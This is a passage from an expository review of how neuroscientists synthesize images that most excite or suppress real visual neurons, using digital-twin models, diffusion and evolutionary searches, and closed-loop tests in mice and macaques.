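Regularization has an additional purpose when the target is a real neuron rather than an artificial unit. Static that strongly activates an artificial unit is a correct solution to the optimization problem, but researchers reject it because it reveals little about how the network handles ordinary images. For a real neuron, the static is more likely to be a wrong prediction by the twin, the model of that neuron's responses, so regularization also has to keep the image within the range where the twin is accurate. A regularizer can serve one purpose well and the other badly. Researchers can also avoid the twin's errors by evolving images using the neuron's recorded responses instead of the twin's predictions, but every attempt then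 uses recording time.

### Priors learned from photographs

A prior is an assumption about which images are likely, made before considering the neuron or unit. Blurring applies a weak prior that favors smooth images. Stronger priors come from the statistics of photographs.

An image can be described as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). For their V4 neurons, Karantzas and colleagues fixed the amplitudes at their average over 10,000 photographs and optimized only the phases. This method comes from MACO, a technique for visualizing artificial networks. It guarantees a natural balance of coarse and fine detail, so it can't produce an image of fine texture alone, even for a neuron that responds best to one. For V1, the group optimized the pixels directly, so some of the visible difference between their V1 and V4 images may come from the change in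 method.

Diffusion models are a stronger prior. They generate images by starting from noise and removing a little of it at each step, as they have learned to do from a large collection of images. In 2023, Pierzchlewicz, Willeke and colleagues, in *Energy Guided Diffusion for Generating Neurally Exciting Images*, used a model of macaque V4 neurons to steer this process. A twin trained on clean photographs can't be relied on for the noisy images along the way, so at each step they first estimated the finished image:

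x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) ε) / √ᾱₜ

Here xₜ is the current noisy image, ε is the diffusion model's estimate of the noise in it, and ᾱₜ is the share of the variance that belongs to the clean image at that step. They passed x̂₀ to the twin, computed how xₜ should change to raise the predicted response, and added that change, multiplied by a constant λ, to the normal denoising step. A larger λ gives more weight to the predicted response and less to keeping the image natural-looking.

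The group compared this diffusion method with gradient ascent on 90 neurons, using two kinds of V4 model. One took its features from an image classifier, and the other, called the attention model, learned everything from neural data. They generated each image on one set of trained networks and scored it on another. When both sets were attention models, the average predicted response was 10.56 for diffusion and 7.59 for gradient ascent. When both were classifier-based, the two methods did about equally well (11.76 and 11.43).

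A prior therefore doesn't always reduce the response. Plain gradient ascent on the attention model had either stopped at poor local maxima or exploited quirks of the networks that generated the images.

The scores were much lower when the generating and scoring models were of different kinds. Images generated with the classifier-based model scored 5.51 on the attention model when made by gradient ascent and 6.53 when made by diffusion. These scores are 52% and 62% of the 10.56 that the attention model's own images achieved. Both models predicted the responses of all 90 neurons reasonably well, but they differed considerably in which images they predicted would excite a neuron most. The prior reduced this difference only modestly.

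Diffusion was also faster, taking 46 seconds per image while gradient ascent took 219, mainly because it needed 50 to 100 steps instead of 1,000. This advantage depends on the method used for comparison, since Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, built a similar sampler for units of an artificial network and found it slower than optimization-based methods.

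In *Transformer brain encoders explain human high-level visual responses* (2025), researchers also applied guided diffusion to whole regions of the human brain. They generated 200 images for each group of regions and displayed the five with the highest predicted activation. The categories in these images matched the regions' known preferences, which is evidence that the brain model had learned the right categories. The match is weaker evidence about the details of the images, because the diffusion model would have produced realistic objects in any case.

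### How much of the image comes from the prior

A stronger prior makes the image easier to read, but it also determines more of what the reader sees. Zhou and colleagues show this mathematically for optimization with a penalty. Let s(x) be a unit's activation, R(x) a penalty for unwanted properties such as roughness, and λ the weight of the penalty. The image that maximizes s(x) − λR(x) is also the most probable image under this distribution:

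π(x) ∝ exp(s(x)) · exp(−λR(x))

The second factor is a prior, even if the researchers thought of R only as a way to clean up the image.

If the prior assumes only that images have the same frequency content as photographs, whose power falls roughly with the square of the frequency, the best image for an LN neuron is Cw instead of the filter w, where C describes how pixels vary together in photographs. Multiplying by C weights each frequency by its power in photographs. If the filter contains a coarse pattern and one twice as fine in equal amounts, the image shows the fine pattern at a quarter of the strength of the coarse one. At equal contrast, w · x is still 86% of its maximum. An image can drive the neuron nearly as well as the true optimum while seriously misrepresenting what the neuron prefers.

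Zhou and colleagues propose drawing several images from a distribution instead of computing a single optimum:

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(βs(x))

Here p(x) is the distribution of natural images, and β sets how strongly the activation counts. At β = 0 the samples are ordinary natural images. q is the closest distribution to p among all those with the same average activation. Its samples show the range of images that activate a unit better than a single extreme image does, but the prior still influences them. For the LN neuron above with a Gaussian prior, for example, the average of the samples is again a multiple of Cw.

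Zhou and colleagues tested their sampler on 100 features of the vision network DINOv3, adjusting each method to reach a similar activation. Four human raters scored how clearly a set of images showed a common concept, from 1 to 4. The sampler averaged 2.92 and MACO 1.92. The sampler also scored higher on automatic measures of image quality, as expected of a method built on a generator of realistic images. Nobody knows the correct description of these features, so the ratings measure how readable the images are but not whether people interpret them correctly. The researchers acknowledge that a natural-image prior may hide evidence that matters to the network but doesn't look natural.

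Another of their experiments, which steered the sampler toward a text description as well as a feature, demonstrates the risk. Across four images, the match with the text rose from about 4 to 41 and the content changed markedly, but the activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7, so one could not tell from the activation how much of the content came from the text.

### Detecting the influence of the prior

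The easiest check is to run the optimization from several starts. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) compares five starts for each region in a model of brain responses. For MT, an area known for processing motion, all five runs produced streaks that resembled frozen movement. Images for V1 and the neighboring area V2 could not always be told apart, so individual runs don't support fine distinctions between those two areas. Agreement between runs shows that the starting noise didn't determine the result, but a prior used in every run can still have shaped all of them. Reporting only the best run, as Pierzchlewicz and colleagues did with the best of three, hides any variation between runs.

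Changing the prior is more informative. A pattern that appears with no prior, a weak prior and a strong prior probably comes from the model of the neuron. If a pattern appears only when the prior is a diffusion model, the diffusion model may have added it.

In *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, Khosla and Wehbe (2026) trained networks to predict activity in human brain scans. They then optimized images without a natural-image prior, because regularized images "may not be truly faithful to the model". For the fusiform face area, which responds strongly to faces, the optimization produced face-like arrangements of large and small circles.

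They then trained another network without any photographs of people. For two randomly chosen locations in the face area, the images it predicted would be most exciting were concentric circles, which earlier studies had found to activate this area strongly. A prior learned from photographs might have turned the circles into a natural round object, perhaps a face. Images made without a prior are harder to interpret, but they show more directly what the network learned.

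Researchers can also measure how much the predicted response falls as the images become more realistic. In the diffusion method, they generate images at several values of λ and plot the predicted response against a measure of realism. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues tried values of 1, 2, 5 and 10, and the predicted response rose as the prior's influence fell. A steep loss of response means that the prior conflicts with what the model responds to most. A small loss is only weak reassurance, since in the LN example the drive fell by 14% but the fine detail was badly distorted. The images along the curve are therefore worth comparing as well as their responses.

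None of these checks can detect errors in the twin itself. To look for such errors, Karantzas and colleagues scored their images on separately trained models and compared the results with predictions for 200,000 photographs and rendered scenes of matching size and contrast. For V4 they needed a different type of network, because the original model's core came from an image classifier and was fixed, so retraining would not have changed it. An image that scores highly on both models probably doesn't depend on the quirks of one network. But models trained on the same recordings can share errors, which only recording the neuron's response to the image can reveal.

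## Showing the images back to the animal

An MEI is a prediction about one neuron, so researchers can test it only if they can find that neuron again. In the 2019 mouse experiment, at least one night passed between the recordings that trained the model and the session that tested its images. The group had to return to the same piece of cortex, pick out 150 cells among thousands, and show the animal each cell's MEI alongside other images that might also excite that cell strongly.

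### Finding the same neurons again

Walker, Sinz and their colleagues kept the window in each mouse's skull at the same angle and position under the microscope from day to day, so they only had to adjust the depth. Each day they also took a detailed three-dimensional picture of the tissue. Software fitted every recorded plane into this picture, which gave each cell a position in shared coordinates, and then paired each target neuron with the nearest cell from the other day. The group repeated the pairing with several such pictures and kept the most frequent match.

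Cell bodies in the cortex lie close together, so a small error in position could match a cell to its neighbor. To check the matches, the group also compared how the cells responded to a set of repeated photographs on the two days. Responses correlated strongly between a cell and its match, but mostly did not correlate between different cells.

The images also had to land on the right part of the visual field. Before each session, the group flashed dark dots at 100 positions on the screen, found where the neurons as a whole responded, and centered the monitor on that point. The alignment was accurate to about 2.5 degrees of visual angle.

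### The test session

For the main comparison, a mouse saw 150 MEIs and the 150 corresponding filters from the LN model, 20 times each in random order. The group mixed in 100 photographs, shown 10 times each, to measure how reliably the neurons were responding that day. With the same timing as before, the 7,000 presentations take about an hour and three quarters.

The random order keeps slow changes in the animal from biasing the comparison. If all the MEIs came first and the mouse then grew drowsy, neurons would seem to prefer their MEIs. When the order is random, drowsiness weakens the responses to both kinds of image about equally.

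The MEIs and filters also had the same brightness and contrast, so higher contrast alone could not explain a stronger response to an MEI. But the filters were often slightly smaller than the MEIs and lacked their fine detail. If contrast is computed over the whole image, a pattern that covers half the area of another has to be about 41% stronger within that area to have the same contrast. This extra strength would probably favor the filters, so it can't explain an advantage for the MEIs.

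To decide whether a single neuron preferred its MEI, the group used Welch's t-test:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the neuron's average responses to the two images, s₁² and s₂² are the variances across repeats, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of repeats. Unlike the ordinary t-test, this version doesn't assume equal variances. Neurons' variances often differ because strong responses tend to vary more. The group called a difference significant if a neuron with no preference would show one at least that large less than 5% of the time.

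With 20 repeats per image, the two averages must differ by about 0.65 standard deviations to reach significance. Many neurons with a real but modest preference will miss that threshold, so a nonsignificant result doesn't mean the neuron responds equally to both images.

Walker and Sinz used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for the neurons as a group. It ranks the neurons by the size of the difference between their two average responses, then checks whether the differences favoring the MEI outweigh the others. With hundreds of neurons, even a small average advantage can produce a tiny p-value, so the counts of individual neurons are more informative.

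### What the mouse neurons did

The group compared the MEIs with four kinds of control image: the linear filter, the best Gabor patch, the best photograph cropped to the MEI's mask, and the same photograph uncropped. The best Gabor patch was the one with the highest predicted response in a fine grid of positions, sizes, orientations, stripe widths and phases. The cropped photograph was the one with the highest predicted response among the 5,000 matched photographs described earlier.

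| Control image | Neurons tested | Stronger average response to MEI | Significantly stronger to MEI | Significantly stronger to control | Expected in the previous column by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear filter | 750 | 569 (76%) | 228 | 10 | about 19 |
| Best Gabor | 150 | 131 (87%) | 93 | 2 | about 4 |
| Best cropped photograph | 150 | 114 (76%) | 52 | 11 | about 4 |
| The same photograph, uncropped | 150 | 102 (68%) | 62 | 11 | about 4 |

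In all four comparisons, the neurons as a group responded more strongly to their MEIs, with p-values below one in a million. If no neuron had any preference, 5% would still show a significant difference, half in each direction, so the last column gives 2.5% of 150 or 750.

The reversals against linear filters and Gabors are fewer than chance would produce, so there is no evidence that any neuron preferred those images. Chance is unlikely to explain all 11 reversals against cropped photographs. If none of the 150 neurons had a preference and their errors were independent, 11 or more reversals would occur about once in 700 experiments. Most of the neurons seem to have preferred their MEI, which makes accidental reversals even less likely. Probably at least seven of the 11 neurons did respond more to the photograph. For those neurons, searching a few thousand photographs was enough to find a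 more exciting image than the one the model ranked highest.

Searching more photographs would have made the test harder. Only about two of the 5,000 had predicted responses within a quarter of the MEI's. At that rate, a million photographs would contain about 400, and some of those would probably come closer. "Better than the best natural image" therefore means better than the best of 5,000, as ranked by the same model that produced the MEI. If the model underestimated the response to a photograph that would have driven the neuron strongly, the group would not have shown it to the mouse.

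The uncropped photographs are a weaker control. They also stimulate the area around the receptive field, which can strengthen or weaken a V1 neuron's response. The group had chosen each photograph based on its cropped version and did not search for the best uncropped one.

The comparison with linear filters pools eight sessions from all five mice, while the other three comparisons each come from a single session with the fifth mouse. The controls therefore can't be ranked by the percentages in the table. MEIs beat Gabors more often than they beat linear filters, but this may be because that mouse's neurons were strictly selected, rather than because Gabors are weaker stimuli.

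The comparison with Gabors is still the most surprising result for neuroscience. Of the 150 neurons, 93 responded significantly more to the MEI than to the best Gabor. If an LN model with a Gabor filter or the standard energy model described these cells correctly, no MEI could reliably evoke a stronger response than the best Gabor.

The MEIs got their advantage over the LN model's filters from the nonlinear part of the neurons' responses, not from being better estimates of a linear filter. The group tested this by using each MEI and each LN filter to predict the neuron's responses to photographs, multiplying it with the photograph pixel by pixel. The LN filters predicted the responses better. The group also fitted an LN model to the CNN's responses instead of the mouse's and got almost the same filters, so the CNN had captured the same linear preference.

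Few of the MEIs made for the other 149 neurons raised a neuron's activity above baseline. Across all the MEIs shown to a mouse, the correlation between predicted and measured responses was 0.68 for the average neuron. This shows that the model can predict which synthetic images will excite a neuron. It is weak evidence that the model predicted the right strength, because a correlation stays the same if every measured response is cut in half. A neuron could respond much less to its own MEI than predicted and still have a high correlation.

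### How the test can go wrong

If the group matches the wrong cell, it tests a neuron with an MEI intended for its neighbor, and the neuron will usually respond weakly. Such mistakes make a successful MEI look like a failure more often than they make a failed one look successful. The signs of a mismatch are a weak response to the neuron's supposed MEI, a strong response to another neuron's MEI, and responses to repeated photographs that differ between the two days.

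A contrast difference would give every MEI an advantage, whatever its pattern, so neurons would respond strongly to most MEIs and not just to their own. The sparse responses in the mice make this explanation unlikely.

If selecting well-predicted neurons has inflated the success rate, the rate will drop when researchers include neurons that the model predicts less well. In *State-dependent pupil dilation rapidly shifts visual feature selectivity*, Franke, Willeke and colleagues (2022) chose 150 mouse V1 neurons at random from those that responded reliably, without requiring that an LN model also predict them well. The next day, more than 65% of them responded more strongly to their own MEI than to any of the 149 others, compared with fewer than 1% expected by chance. However, the other MEIs were designed for different neurons, so this test was easier than one against the best photograph.

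If the digital twin overestimates responses to synthetic images but predicts responses to photographs accurately, a photograph that it ranked below a synthetic image may evoke the stronger response. This could explain the 11 reversals in the fifth mouse.

Finally, the animal's state can change between the recording and the test, or during the test. If all responses become stronger or weaker together, showing the images in random order keeps the comparison between them fair, but the predicted response strengths will be wrong. A change in what the neuron prefers is more serious, because an MEI that was correct on the first day may no longer be the best image. To detect this, researchers can sort the repeats by pupil size or running speed and check whether the neuron's preference changes with either.

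### When preferences change with the animal's state

Franke and colleagues investigated such a change. They showed mice photographs in green and ultraviolet, the two colors to which mouse cones are most sensitive, and gave the twin the animal's pupil size and running speed as inputs alongside the image. They could then compute two MEIs for the same neuron, one for a quiet animal with a small pupil and one for a running animal with a large pupil. They measured color preference by the spectral contrast:

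SC = (g − u) / (g + u)

Here g and u are the strengths of the MEI's green and ultraviolet parts, so SC is 1 for a purely green image and −1 for a purely ultraviolet one. In the quiet state, nearly all neurons preferred more green than ultraviolet. In the active state, their preference shifted toward ultraviolet, but the shapes in the MEIs stayed largely the same. In four of the six mice, the shift already appeared when the model's active-state data came only from the first second after the mouse became active.

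To test whether their method could recover color preferences, the group simulated neurons with known Gabor filters in each color and trained the model on their responses. The model recovered the preferences but slightly underestimated the most extreme ones. This test checked the method against a known mechanism, but one the researchers had built themselves.

The researchers tested the predicted shift in real neurons with flashed green and ultraviolet dots instead of state-specific MEIs. They sorted the responses by pupil size and found the shift toward ultraviolet in the back and middle of V1. In the front of V1, the shift appeared only when they compared more extreme pupil sizes.

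The group then used eye drops to show that the pupil caused the shift. Widening the pupils with atropine shifted the preference toward ultraviolet even in mice that were sitting still, and active mice showed no significant shift when carbachol narrowed their pupils. The pupil's area can grow almost tenfold when a mouse becomes active, and the extra light moves vision from the rods, which are most sensitive to green, toward the cones.

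The 2019 experiment used grayscale images, so a change in color preference matters less there. It is also reassuring that models trained separately on the atropine and carbachol sessions produced MEIs for matched neurons with shapes very similar to those from the ordinary sessions. But an MEI computed for color images is the best image only for a particular state, and a test that ignores pupil size averages over several states.

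### Letting the neuron guide the search

Neurons in the higher visual areas of macaques are a harder target than those in mouse V1. In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network Reveals Coding*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) searched for images that excite a neuron without using a model of it. Their method, XDREAM, uses the neuron's measured responses to choose which images to try next.

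The images come from a generative network that had learned from more than a million photographs. It turns a code of 4,096 numbers into a color picture. A genetic algorithm, which imitates breeding and natural selection, searches among the codes:

1. Start with 40 codes that produce random gray textures.
2. Show each of the 40 pictures to the monkey for a tenth of a second and count the neuron's spikes between 70 and 200 milliseconds after the picture appears, minus its background activity.
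3. Carry over the ten codes with the strongest responses unchanged.
4. Make 30 new codes, each mixing two parent codes in a ratio of three to one. Codes with stronger responses are more likely to become parents. Each number in a new code also has a one in four chance of a random change.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, for up to 250 generations over one to three hours.

A single response is noisy, so a mediocre picture can get into the top ten by luck. The top ten go into the next generation unchanged, so the animal sees them again, and a picture that got in by luck will usually drop out.

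Before using XDREAM on monkeys, the group tested it on an artificial network that classifies photographs. As they would with a neuron, they used only each unit's responses, not its gradient. For most of the 400 units they tested, the evolved picture produced a stronger response than any of 1.4 million photographs. The best possible image for a first-layer unit can be calculated directly from its weights, and the evolved pictures for these units resembled that image.

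The group then ran 46 experiments on neurons in the inferotemporal cortex of six monkeys. Some electrodes isolated a single neuron, and others picked up a few neighboring ones. The response to the evolving pictures rose significantly in 45 of the 46 experiments, by an average of 25 to 84 spikes per second depending on the monkey. The group also showed a fixed set of reference images in every generation, including faces, body parts and places. Responses to these stayed about the same or fell slightly, so the rise did not come from a general increase in the neurons' activity.

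One well-studied neuron's response to the evolving pictures rose by about 52 spikes per second, while its response to the reference images fell by about 16. Three separate runs with this neuron each produced a brown object topped by a smaller pink or brown area with dark spots. Among 2,550 natural images, the neuron responded best to the faces and upper bodies of monkeys. The evolved pictures were therefore consistent with its responses to natural images, though they did not look much like monkeys.

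The strongest response to an evolved picture differed significantly from the strongest response to a reference image in 25 of the 46 experiments, and in 24 of these the response to the evolved picture was stronger. In the other 21, the difference was not significant. One recording site responded about 4% more to photographs of a member of the animal-care staff in a mask and gown, whom the monkeys saw every day. Its evolved pictures somewhat resembled that person.

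The group checked the method against independently measured preferences in the V1 of a seventh monkey. They used gratings (patterns of parallel stripes) to measure which orientations the recording sites preferred, then evolved pictures for the same sites. In five of the six experiments, the orientations in the part of the evolved picture inside the receptive field matched the preferred ones significantly better than chance. The average correlation was 0.59, compared with 0.01 after shuffling. The test measured only which orientations dominated the picture, so a picture full of corners and curves could still pass it. For that reason, and because the species differ, the result doesn't conflict with the complex MEIs from mouse V1.

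### Comparing evolved and model-based images

Evolved images and MEIs can both be misleading, usually for different reasons. An MEI can result from an error in the digital twin. Evolved images avoid this problem because the method uses no twin, but they may result from noisy responses or a search that stopped too early. The MEI doesn't depend on how one such search happened to go, because the twin was trained on thousands of responses.

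Agreement between the two methods on a neuron's pattern is stronger evidence than either result alone, because a quirk of the twin and an accident of the evolution would have to lead to the same wrong answer. Suppose each method suggests a wrong pattern for one neuron in five and their errors are independent. Both would then be wrong for one neuron in 25, and they would rarely produce the same wrong pattern.

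The two methods' errors are not fully independent. Ponce's generative network was trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, and many models of monkey visual cortex use features from networks trained on the same collection. Both methods could therefore add the same animal-like texture. Agreement between images is more convincing if at least one comes from a method with little or no natural-image prior.

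Ponce and colleagues directly compared evolved images with images synthesized from a model at two recording sites in one monkey. While evolving pictures, they also recorded responses to photographs. They fitted these responses with a weighted sum of features from one layer of the image classifier AlexNet, then used this model's gradient to produce images, optimizing either the pixels directly or the code of the same generative network. In a new session, they showed the monkey these images, the evolved ones and photographs, at least 25 times each.

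The evolved pictures excited the neurons significantly more than the model-based ones did, even when both were made with the same generative network, so the generator's prior can't explain the difference. The model had predicted responses to photographs reasonably well, but it overestimated responses to its own images and underestimated responses to the evolved ones. This is the sign of an error in the twin described above, and a check on photographs alone would not have revealed it.

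The comparison covers only two sites, and the model was simpler than the digital twins in later experiments. It shows that a model that scores well on photographs can fail when researchers optimize images on it, but not how often this happens with a better model. The evolutionary search also had an advantage, because it could test pictures for hours on the same neurons used for the comparison.

An evolution typically produces images for only one site, but a twin, after one recording session, can produce images for all the neurons it predicts well. Researchers can also use the twin to study other changes to the image without the monkey.

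### Model-based loops in monkey V4

Ponce's paper appeared in *Cell* on 2 May 2019, the same day *Science* published another study of synthetic images for monkey neurons (Williams, *Machine Learning Optimizes Images for Stimulating Monkey Neurons*). The 2019 V4 study by Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo used a model-based loop with permanently implanted electrodes. According to later work, the signals from these electrodes probably mixed the spikes of several neurons. It is therefore unclear whether the complex images reflected the preferences of single neurons or a mixture.

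In *Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area V4*, Willeke, Restivo and colleagues (2026) tested synthesized images on single neurons. A thin probe with 32 recording contacts let them separate the spikes of neighboring cells. They reinserted the probe for each session and could not count on finding the same neurons the next day, so they had to record, train the model, compute the MEIs and test them in one day.

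The monkey first looked at photographs for 600 trials, each with 15 images. The group then fitted the neuron-specific part of the model, keeping fixed a core taken from an image classifier. The fitting took about two minutes. They selected the six neurons that the model predicted best and computed their MEIs. To make controls for each neuron, they cropped 5,000 new photographs with the masks of ten of its MEIs. From the resulting 50,000 candidates, they took the seven with the highest predicted responses. The monkey then saw one MEI and seven controls for each neuron, along with some of the earlier photographs.

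Even within one day, the group had to check that they were recording from the same neurons. They matched spikes by their electrical shape and required that at least 95% of a cell's spikes in one part of the recording belong to the same cell in the other. This left 82 neurons from 24 sessions. They then dropped 27 neurons whose responses to repeated photographs correlated below 0.5 between the two parts. These may have included both wrong matches and correctly matched cells with noisy or changing responses.

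The remaining 55 neurons, all from one monkey, responded more strongly on average to their MEIs than to the matched photographs. They responded less to images designed for other neurons. The correlation between predicted and measured responses was 0.61 for both photographs and synthetic images, so the model was not measurably less accurate on synthetic images than on photographs, the kind of image it was trained on. The simpler model in Ponce's comparison did lose accuracy on synthetic images. Predictions of the absolute strength of responses were less reliable, which the group attributes to slow drifts in the firing rates of some neurons.

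They also changed how they computed MEIs partway through. In the first 16 sessions they used ordinary gradient ascent with blurring. In the last eight, they optimized a transparency mask together with the image and placed the result on random photographs, so that only the parts that mattered for the response stayed visible. Images from the two methods did about equally well in the animal, which suggests that the result does not depend on the details of the optimization.

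The sample is small and consists of the best-predicted neurons in each session, so it is weak evidence about V4 neurons in general. The group recorded more than 1,200 neurons in V4 and computed MEIs for the 889 that the model predicted best, but tested only these 55 in the animal. The test also compares averages over all 55, so some neurons could respond more strongly to one of the photographs, as in the mouse, even if the MEIs have a clear advantage on average.

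In the reviews *eLife* published with Willeke's paper, one reviewer objected that the group had tried only one network architecture, so the MEIs might reflect the network or its training images instead of the neurons. Another comment in the reviews was about the finding that V4's MEIs resemble the feature visualizations of artificial networks. Some of that resemblance may come from the model's core, which was taken from an artificial network trained on photographs.

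The responses in the animal partly address this objection. The neurons responded more to the MEIs than to photographs of the same size and contrast, which we would not expect if the MEIs reflected only the network. But a model with a different core might have produced a different image that excited the same neuron equally well or better. To test this, the group would have to compute MEIs with several kinds of network and test them all on the same neuron in one session.

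## Testing invariance and suppression as well as the strongest response

A neuron can respond to its MEI exactly as predicted while most of its behavior remains unknown. Suppose three model neurons have the same Gabor patch as an MEI. The first is an LN neuron that is silent at rest. The second is an energy neuron, which has many other equally good MEIs. The third fires steadily at rest, and an image raises or lowers its rate depending on how well the image matches its filter. All three respond strongly to the patch, so showing it can't distinguish them, but their responses to its photographic negative differ. The LN neuron stays silent, the energy neuron responds as strongly as before, and the steadily firing neuron drops below its resting rate.

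Researchers have therefore extended the inception loop to compute sets of different images that should all excite the same neuron, which reveals its invariances. They also compute images that should suppress the neuron.

### Different images for the same neuron

Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, computed 20 images for each neuron, which they call varied exciting inputs (VEIs). Their recordings and digital twins closely follow the 2019 mouse experiment. They began with 20 noisy copies of a neuron's MEI, x*, and adjusted all 20 together to reduce this loss:

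L = (1/20) Σ max(0.85 − r̂(xᵢ)/r̂(x*), 0) − λ min ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖

The first term is zero once every image has a predicted response of at least 85% of the MEI's. The second term rewards the pixel-by-pixel distance between the two most similar images in the set. Rewarding the average distance would allow ten near-copies of one image and ten of another. The constant λ sets the weight given to diversity, and the group kept the set with the largest λ at which every image still reached 85%. They chose 85% because a lower threshold had added little diversity in earlier work on simulated complex cells.

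To check the method against a known mechanism, they simulated 60 simple cells (LN neurons with Gabor filters) and 60 complex cells. They trained twins on noisy simulated responses to 5,000 photographs and computed VEIs from the twins. Each simple cell's VEIs were nearly identical Gabor patches, and each complex cell's VEIs had stripes in different positions, as they should. Diversity scores for the 10,228 real V1 neurons, computed only from their twins, spread continuously between 0 (an ideal simple cell) and 1 (an ideal complex cell).

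The group then showed the images to the mice, testing 500 neurons in eight animals. Most were neurons with diverse VEIs, since a neuron without invariances would make the test trivial. The average response to a neuron's VEIs was 75% of its response to the MEI, significantly below the 85% the twin had predicted. This is still a strong response, since the twin predicted that only 0.17% of 41 million photograph crops would exceed even 64% of the response to the MEI.

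In two of the mice, the group showed 1,490 individual VEIs for 149 neurons, 20 times each. Only 18.4% of the images evoked a response significantly below 85% of the MEI's. This figure overstates the neurons' invariance, because a test on 20 noisy responses often misses a real difference. Correcting for this, the group estimated that a typical VEI evoked between 64% and 73% of the MEI's response, so the neurons were only partly invariant to the changes in the image.

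A set of images near the MEI might excite a neuron simply because they resemble the MEI. To rule this out, the group made two kinds of control image that were closer to the MEI than any of the VEIs were. One kind changed the MEI in random directions, and the other consisted of similar-looking photograph crops. An LN neuron should prefer these controls. If two images have the same norm c, then:

‖x − x*‖² = 2c² − 2 x · x*

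A smaller distance from x* therefore means a larger x · x*. An LN neuron's MEI is its filter, so a closer image never evokes a weaker response from it. The mouse neurons, however, responded less strongly to the closer images. In 318 neurons from five mice, the randomly changed images evoked 55% of the response to the VEIs, and the photographs evoked 63%. These measured responses are strong evidence against a single linear filter.

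Mice have poor eyesight, so the VEIs could also have looked alike to them. The group showed two VEIs per neuron 20 times each and trained a classifier to tell which one the mouse was seeing, using the activity of all the recorded neurons. Its median accuracy was 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. So the difference between the images did reach V1, even though the target neuron responded strongly to both.

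### A fixed pattern beside a texture

In many neurons, the VEIs varied in one part of the receptive field and stayed the same in another. Ding and colleagues call this bipartite invariance. They described it with a simple formula for the images:

x = m_V T + m_F x*

T is a large texture, computed so that random pieces of it excite the neuron. The mask m_V cuts out the variable subfield, which any piece of the texture can fill. The mask m_F cuts out the fixed subfield, which always contains the same part of the MEI. If the variable subfield covers the whole receptive field, the formula describes a neuron that responds to the texture regardless of its position, much as a complex cell responds to stripes.

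In the mice, images with texture throughout the receptive field evoked only 31% of the response to the original VEIs, while images with texture beside the fixed pattern evoked 86%. A formula with two masks and one texture therefore reproduces most of the response to images found by the unrestricted search. On the twin, overlaying the texture and the fixed pattern across the whole receptive field worked less well than keeping them apart.

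Several of the group's other conclusions depend on the twin. They gave it 8 million images made of gratings, some with a single grating and others with different gratings on an object and its background. Of 1,200 V1 neurons, 99.1% had their highest predicted response to an image containing a boundary. Three of the four image types could contain a boundary, which partly explains the high percentage. But most simulated simple and complex cells preferred a single grating, so the image set alone doesn't explain the result. The variable subfield usually preferred finer detail than the fixed one. Ding and colleagues compare this to "high-low frequency detectors", units in artificial networks that respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other. They suggest that the neurons help find the edges of objects, but they did not show these grating images to the mice.

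### Invariance and wiring in the MICrONS mouse

MICrONS is a dataset from one mouse that combines the responses of more than 75,000 neurons with a map of their connections from electron microscopy. Researchers had to slice the brain to make the map, so nobody can show that mouse new images. The mouse had also watched mostly videos, but the VEI method needs a model of responses to still images. Ding and colleagues therefore used a video-trained twin to predict the neurons' responses to 5,100 photographs, then trained a second model on those predictions.

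They tested this indirect route in three other mice, which saw both the photographs and the MICrONS videos. In 399 neurons, VEIs from the indirect model evoked 80% of the MEI's response, about as much as VEIs from a model trained directly on photographs. The two models' diversity scores, which measure how invariant each neuron is, had a correlation of only 0.46. The method therefore finds exciting images reliably, but its ranking of neurons by invariance is noisy.

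In the MICrONS mouse, the group examined 19 neurons and their 706 connections to other neurons in the same layers of V1. The receiving neurons had diversity scores 0.16 higher on average than the neurons that sent them signals. This fits the old idea that neurons build invariance by combining less invariant inputs. But the score was also 0.14 higher for nearby neurons that the same 19 cells could have contacted but did not, so only the small remaining difference (p = 0.04) is linked to the connections. The invariances are also predictions, although the wiring was measured.

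### Images that suppress a neuron

A neuron that is silent at rest can't respond less than that. A neuron with a steady resting rate can, and for such neurons an account of what excites them covers only half of their range. Karantzas and colleagues looked for the other half in macaques and mice by computing LEIs and by ranking large sets of images by predicted response. They kept only neurons for which the twin's predictions correlated above 0.4 with the average response to test photographs:

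| Area | Neurons recorded | Neurons kept | Images ranked per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaque V1 | 453 | 443 | 1.28 million |
| Macaque V4 | 394 | 205 | 1.28 million |
| Mouse V1 | 598 | 561 | 200,000 |
| Mouse LM (next to V1) | 350 | 325 | 200,000 |
| Mouse LI (beyond LM) | 126 | 113 | 200,000 |

To separate neurons that respond to a few images from neurons that respond in a graded way to most, they computed the skewness of each neuron's predicted responses:

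κ = average of ((r − μ)/σ)³

Here μ is the mean response and σ is the standard deviation. The skewness is 0 when responses spread evenly above and below the mean, and large when most responses are weak and a few are very strong. The group divided the neurons at a skewness of 2, the value for an exponential distribution, and said they chose it for convenience because the neurons form a continuum. In the monkeys, 315 of the 443 V1 neurons and 168 of the 205 V4 neurons had a skewness below 2. These neurons tended to have higher resting rates. The correlation between the predicted skewness and that of the recorded responses was 0.54 in macaque V1, 0.66 in V4 and at least 0.80 in the mouse areas.

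The standard models predict different LEIs. In an LN neuron, the image that lowers w · x most is the negative of the filter, which has the same stripes with light and dark exchanged. In the energy model, any image that neither filter responds to gives a response of zero, so the weakest images share no particular pattern. The group simulated both types of neuron and ranked 200,000 images for each, and the weakest images matched these predictions.

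The twins of real neurons gave different results. In macaque V1, a neuron's LEIs and lowest-ranked photographs often shared a texture, an orientation or a stripe width that differed from what excited it. In V4, they showed particular contours, colors and textures. Karantzas and colleagues ran ten optimizations for every LEI and MEI, each from different noise, so readers can check how much the images depend on the starting noise. In mice, they only ranked images and did not synthesize LEIs.

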